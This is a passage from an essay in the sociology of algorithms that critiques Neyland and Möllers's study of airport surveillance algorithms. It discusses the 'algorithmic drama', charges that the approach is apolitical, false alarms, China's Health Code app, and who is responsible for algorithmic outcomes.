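The book's introduction cites the article once, for the advice that researchers should take code seriously and also study the wider "set of associations" through which algorithms might be said to act. Neyland attributes this advice to "software studies scholars" but cites only his own article with Möllers for it.

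### The "algorithmic drama"

Much of that introduction criticises what Neyland calls the "algorithmic drama", a phrase he shares with the sociologist Malte Ziewitz. He uses it for stories that present algorithms as both powerful and impossible to read, so that nobody can know them, limit them or challenge what they produce. He finds such stories in newspapers as well as in academic work. His examples include employers who sift job applicants with automated personality tests, and a Nutella campaign in which an algorithm designed seven million different labels. He objects that these stories never explain what the algorithm consists of or how it produces its effects.

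This criticism is fair to the Nutella story, where the algorithm was the selling point. It is less fair to another of his examples, predictive policing in the United States. As he retells it, software maps past arrests, officers patrol the neighbourhoods it marks, and the arrests they make there keep those neighbourhoods on the map. His account already shows people, records and software producing an effect together, and the story is alarming because of how they do so.

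The anthropologist Nick Seaver used "Algorithmic drama" as a heading in *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do* (2018), where he collected his colleagues' more pessimistic slogans, such as "slave to the algorithm". The phrase seems to have caught on more readily than "algorithmic association", Neyland and Möllers's term for their own theory.

### What later work takes from the article

David Leslie's 2019 guide to AI ethics and safety lists Neyland and Möllers's article in its bibliography, as does S. E. Sachs's 2019 study of algorithms and art data, published in the same journal as the article, but these listings are weak evidence of influence. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, cites Sachs among those who find that technology firms conceal how much human labour their software needs. That is close to Neyland and Möllers's theme, but Christin lists Neyland's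 book and not the article. Kühne and Paul (2024), in *Gut Feelings and Algorithms*, studied how police, security screeners and researchers look for harmful intentions at German airports, and they cite nothing by Neyland.

The article is also easy to confuse with *If…Then* (2018), a book by Taina Bucher, who contributed to the same special issue. Bucher writes about Facebook's news feed, its users and the work of news professionals. She argues that algorithms "do not merely have power and politics" but also help to produce ways of acting and knowing. By writing "merely", she seems to grant that algorithms have power, which separates her from Neyland and Möllers.

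Poechhacker's *Democratic Algorithms* (2024) may make the most use of the argument. He lists the article in his bibliography, but draws on two of Neyland's solo papers when he discusses the power of algorithms. In 2016 he joined a German public broadcaster that was building a video-on-demand site with a recommender system. The broadcaster had a legal duty to offer a broad range of information, but recommenders usually pick items similar to those a viewer has already watched. Poechhacker describes how engineers, managers and lawyers each dealt with a somewhat different algorithm, as a technical object, as part of the organisation and as a legal problem, and how the project had to reconcile these versions.

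Like Neyland and Möllers, Poechhacker treats an algorithm's agency as an effect of relations, and notes that an algorithm without access to a database will produce nothing. But he adds that algorithms order social life as well as result from it. Once an organisation has installed an algorithm that decides who gets a job or where police go, he calls it an "indeed powerful actor" that hides the mess behind it. This position seems better than the article's because it keeps the history of how the algorithm came to work while also letting us say that a working algorithm makes a difference, as the objection from power as a capacity requires.

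### Is the approach apolitical?

In *How should we theorize algorithms* (2019), Lee and Björklund Larsen used a joke about car engines to sort research on algorithms into five types. Some researchers go "under the hood" to find the politics built into the code. Others stay above it and study what people do with algorithms. Ziewitz, for example, walked through Oxford with a friend, following an algorithm with strict rules about where to turn, and the two were soon arguing about which way it required them to go. Researchers who follow actor-network theory work between these two approaches, tracing how human and non-human parts act together. A fourth group studies the lives around the hood, such as those of people harmed by a classification system, and a fifth examines researchers' own assumptions.

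Lee and Björklund Larsen do not say where the airport study belongs, but its debt to Latour puts it on the middle road. They report that critics have called this approach apolitical and said that it overlooks the struggles of weaker actors and the political effects algorithms could have. They cite the political theorist Langdon Winner, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, and Galis and Lee, so Lee is partly reporting his own criticism. Winner complained in 1993 that sociologists of technology explained where devices came from but neglected their effects on people. Star's 1991 essay starts from her allergy to onions, which made ordering a hamburger at McDonald's slow and awkward in a system that served everyone else quickly. A network can be stable for people who fit its standards while others have to work around it, and a researcher who follows its builders may never meet those others.

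A false alarm is a good test of whether this applies to Neyland and Möllers. They record how the flood of alerts at the airport affected the project team, and it is clear how such a system would have affected the operators. But the two people hugging and the person reading the departure board appear only as the software's mistakes. Probably nothing happened to them, since the operators carried on as usual during the test. In regular use, a guard might have come over. Even if nobody approached the couple, a false alarm could have left their images on file. That problem cannot come up in the article because it leaves out the project's privacy purpose.

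In the German project, Robin's rule about unusual paths is even closer to Star's example of the onions. A traveller with a visual impairment could easily trigger an alarm every time she caught a train, and so could someone who lives in the station. Neyland and Möllers explain well why the researchers chose this rule, but they do not ask who would trigger the alarm.

Kühne and Paul's fieldwork gives some idea of what happens after an alarm, which a study of developers could not have done. When a test for explosives comes back positive, screeners have a set sequence of steps, which includes searching the passenger's body again by hand. In one case they settled the matter with a friendly conversation and did not escalate it. How much trouble a false alarm causes a passenger therefore depends partly on whether the staff find the passenger's story plausible, and presumably not everyone gets the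 friendly conversation.

The best defence of Neyland and Möllers is that they studied prototypes, which had not yet harmed anyone. This excuses the gap in their evidence, but only a study of a system in use could show whether their approach can deal with harm when it occurs.

*Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu 2021) examines Health Code, the phone app that Chinese cities used during the COVID-19 pandemic to rate people's risk of infection as green, yellow or red. The rule at the entrance to a shop or housing estate was simple (IF the code is green, THEN let the person in), but making it work took inspectors, charged phones, a mobile signal and clear boundaries. One community worker had to put up iron fences around an old estate that people could walk into from any side, and residents kept jumping over them. This part of the analysis closely resembles Neyland and Möllers's,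 but Liu also examines errors, exclusions and the ways people got round the system. In 2019, about 897 million of China's 1.4 billion people had a phone with internet access, so some 500 million had none shortly before people needed one to enter a supermarket.

So the approach can deal with inequality when the researcher looks for it, but Liu's own evidence has a version of the same weakness. The 38 interviewees had all used Health Code in the previous two months and spoke to the researchers through a messaging app, and all but one had only ever had a green code. People without phones or with red codes are largely missing. They are harder to recruit than engineers or smartphone users, so the bias towards better-connected people may come from the practicalities of fieldwork as much as from Latour's theory.

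### Matzner's complaint about detail

Another criticism is that so much detail can obscure the algorithm itself. Matzner (2024), in *Algorithms as complementary abstractions*, sees two opposite habits in the research. Some studies group very different technologies under the single word "algorithm". Others focus so closely on data sets, software libraries, interfaces and material conditions that these come to account for whatever the algorithm seemed to do. Matzner cites Beer, Bucher and Rob Kitchin from the special issue but not Neyland and Möllers, so he isn't answering them directly.

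In a review of Matzner's 2023 book on the same theme, Griessl gives examples of two extremes. One is the concept of "algorithmic culture", which is so general that it obscures the technology. The other is Seaver's remark that if you press on any algorithmic decision, you will find many human ones. Neyland found much the same at the airport, where investigating an alarm led to mapmakers, thresholds and a badly hung camera.

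Matzner proposes that an algorithm is a relation between something abstract and something concrete, and that researchers need to study both together. In Matzner's account, the concrete parts do not simply determine the algorithm, because the algorithm also changes them. Griessl mentions the links between a plagiarism checker's "originality score" for an essay and the neoliberal university, and between punch-card machines and the ideal of efficient administration.

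The airport demonstration fits this rather well, because the luggage rule needed one good spot on the floor and also changed what that spot was for. Neyland's project and the later system of Vrsalovic and colleagues used nearly the same luggage rule with different equipment in different places. The algorithm's abstract side explains this similarity. Neyland and Möllers have more trouble explaining it, because if an algorithm were only its local associations, it would be hard to say what the two systems have in common.

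Neyland and Möllers do keep the rule in view, organising much of the article around its two halves, but they do not explain why this rule, and not some other, keeps turning up. The explanation presumably involves what airports and police forces think an unattended bag means, which is again a political question. Matzner says that one of his motives is to connect close studies of particular technologies with general political concerns, so his criticism is related to the charge of being apolitical. However, his proposal is so broad that it gives a fieldworker little guidance on which abstractions to look for.

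### Who answers for an alarm

If cameras, code, lighting and staff produce a false alarm together, it may be unclear who is to blame. Neyland and Möllers's view has the advantage of ruling out the excuse that the algorithm did it. *Algorithmic Authority* (2022), a study of Bitcoin, reports a similar worry from other critics, who object to crediting algorithms with agency because this hides their developers' responsibility. The study itself locates agency neither entirely in the code nor entirely in the people, but it adds that developers have more ability to act than users, since they can change an algorithm in ways that users cannot. The phrase "distributed agency" doesn't imply that agency is shared equally, but it doesn't show who or what has more of it.

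There is also a risk that everyone holds someone else responsible. The German project came close to this when Robin left the threshold to a future user, who might well have assumed that the engineers had chosen a sensible setting. People can also shift responsibility onto the algorithm itself. Lee and Björklund Larsen describe Philip Roscoe's study of a British algorithm for allocating kidneys, in which hospital staff "game" the system on behalf of patients they consider worthy and also use it to escape heart-wrenching decisions. Sometimes the wrong person is blamed. Christin, who argues that people still make essential choices in automated systems, cites Madeleine Clare Elish's work on the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for the operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

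None of this follows from spreading agency by itself, because contributing to an outcome is different from being answerable for it. A shiny floor helped to cause false alarms at the airport, but nobody would blame it for them. More than one person can also be fully responsible for the same outcome, as when a manager insists on a faulty system and an engineer hides its faults. Neyland and Möllers offer a good way to find out who contributed, but deciding who is responsible also requires asking who knew about the problem, who could have changed it and whose job it was. Their theory has no particular place for these questions.

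Poechhacker warns that leaving the decisions to developers creates an "illusion of singular accountability". He points to scholars who want proper procedures for developing sensitive systems, partly because some effects appear only once a system is in use. This argument fits the surveillance projects, where no single person could have answered for everything. But a procedure still needs someone with the authority to stop the work. At the airport, the coordinator who had that kind of authority was also the person most determined to hold a successful demonstration.

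In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the leaders of some organisations can change how their algorithms treat billions of people at once, "without relying on anyone else's voluntary or intentional compliance". This is a reason to think that responsibility may sometimes be more concentrated than Neyland and Möllers suggest, and it comes close to directly denying Latour's translation model. A follower of Latour could point out that somebody still has to write the code and run the servers, but those people do not usually get to reinterpret each new instruction, and the users it affects have even less say. Lazar's description suits a large online platform better than a security alarm, which still passes through staff who can ignore it, as the Paris transport operator's staff mostly did.

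In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar also expects the claim that AI systems themselves exercise power to become less and less controversial. He points out that exercising power requires a kind of agency quite different from moral agency. If he is right, the dispute over whether algorithms have power matters less for accountability than it first appears. We could accept that the luggage rule had power over travellers and still blame only people for how that power was used.

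Neyland himself distinguishes accountability from transparency. Anyone can read the luggage rules in his book, but he argues that reading them does little to make the algorithm accountable, because that requires following its effects and the relations behind them. In an earlier article on the "ethical" surveillance system, Neyland tried to combine the usual demand for openness with a closer study of how people make sense of their actions and account for them to one another. Both aims are sensible, but a traveller who wanted to complain about being stopped would need to know who chose the ten-metre distance, and neither the article nor the book names that person.
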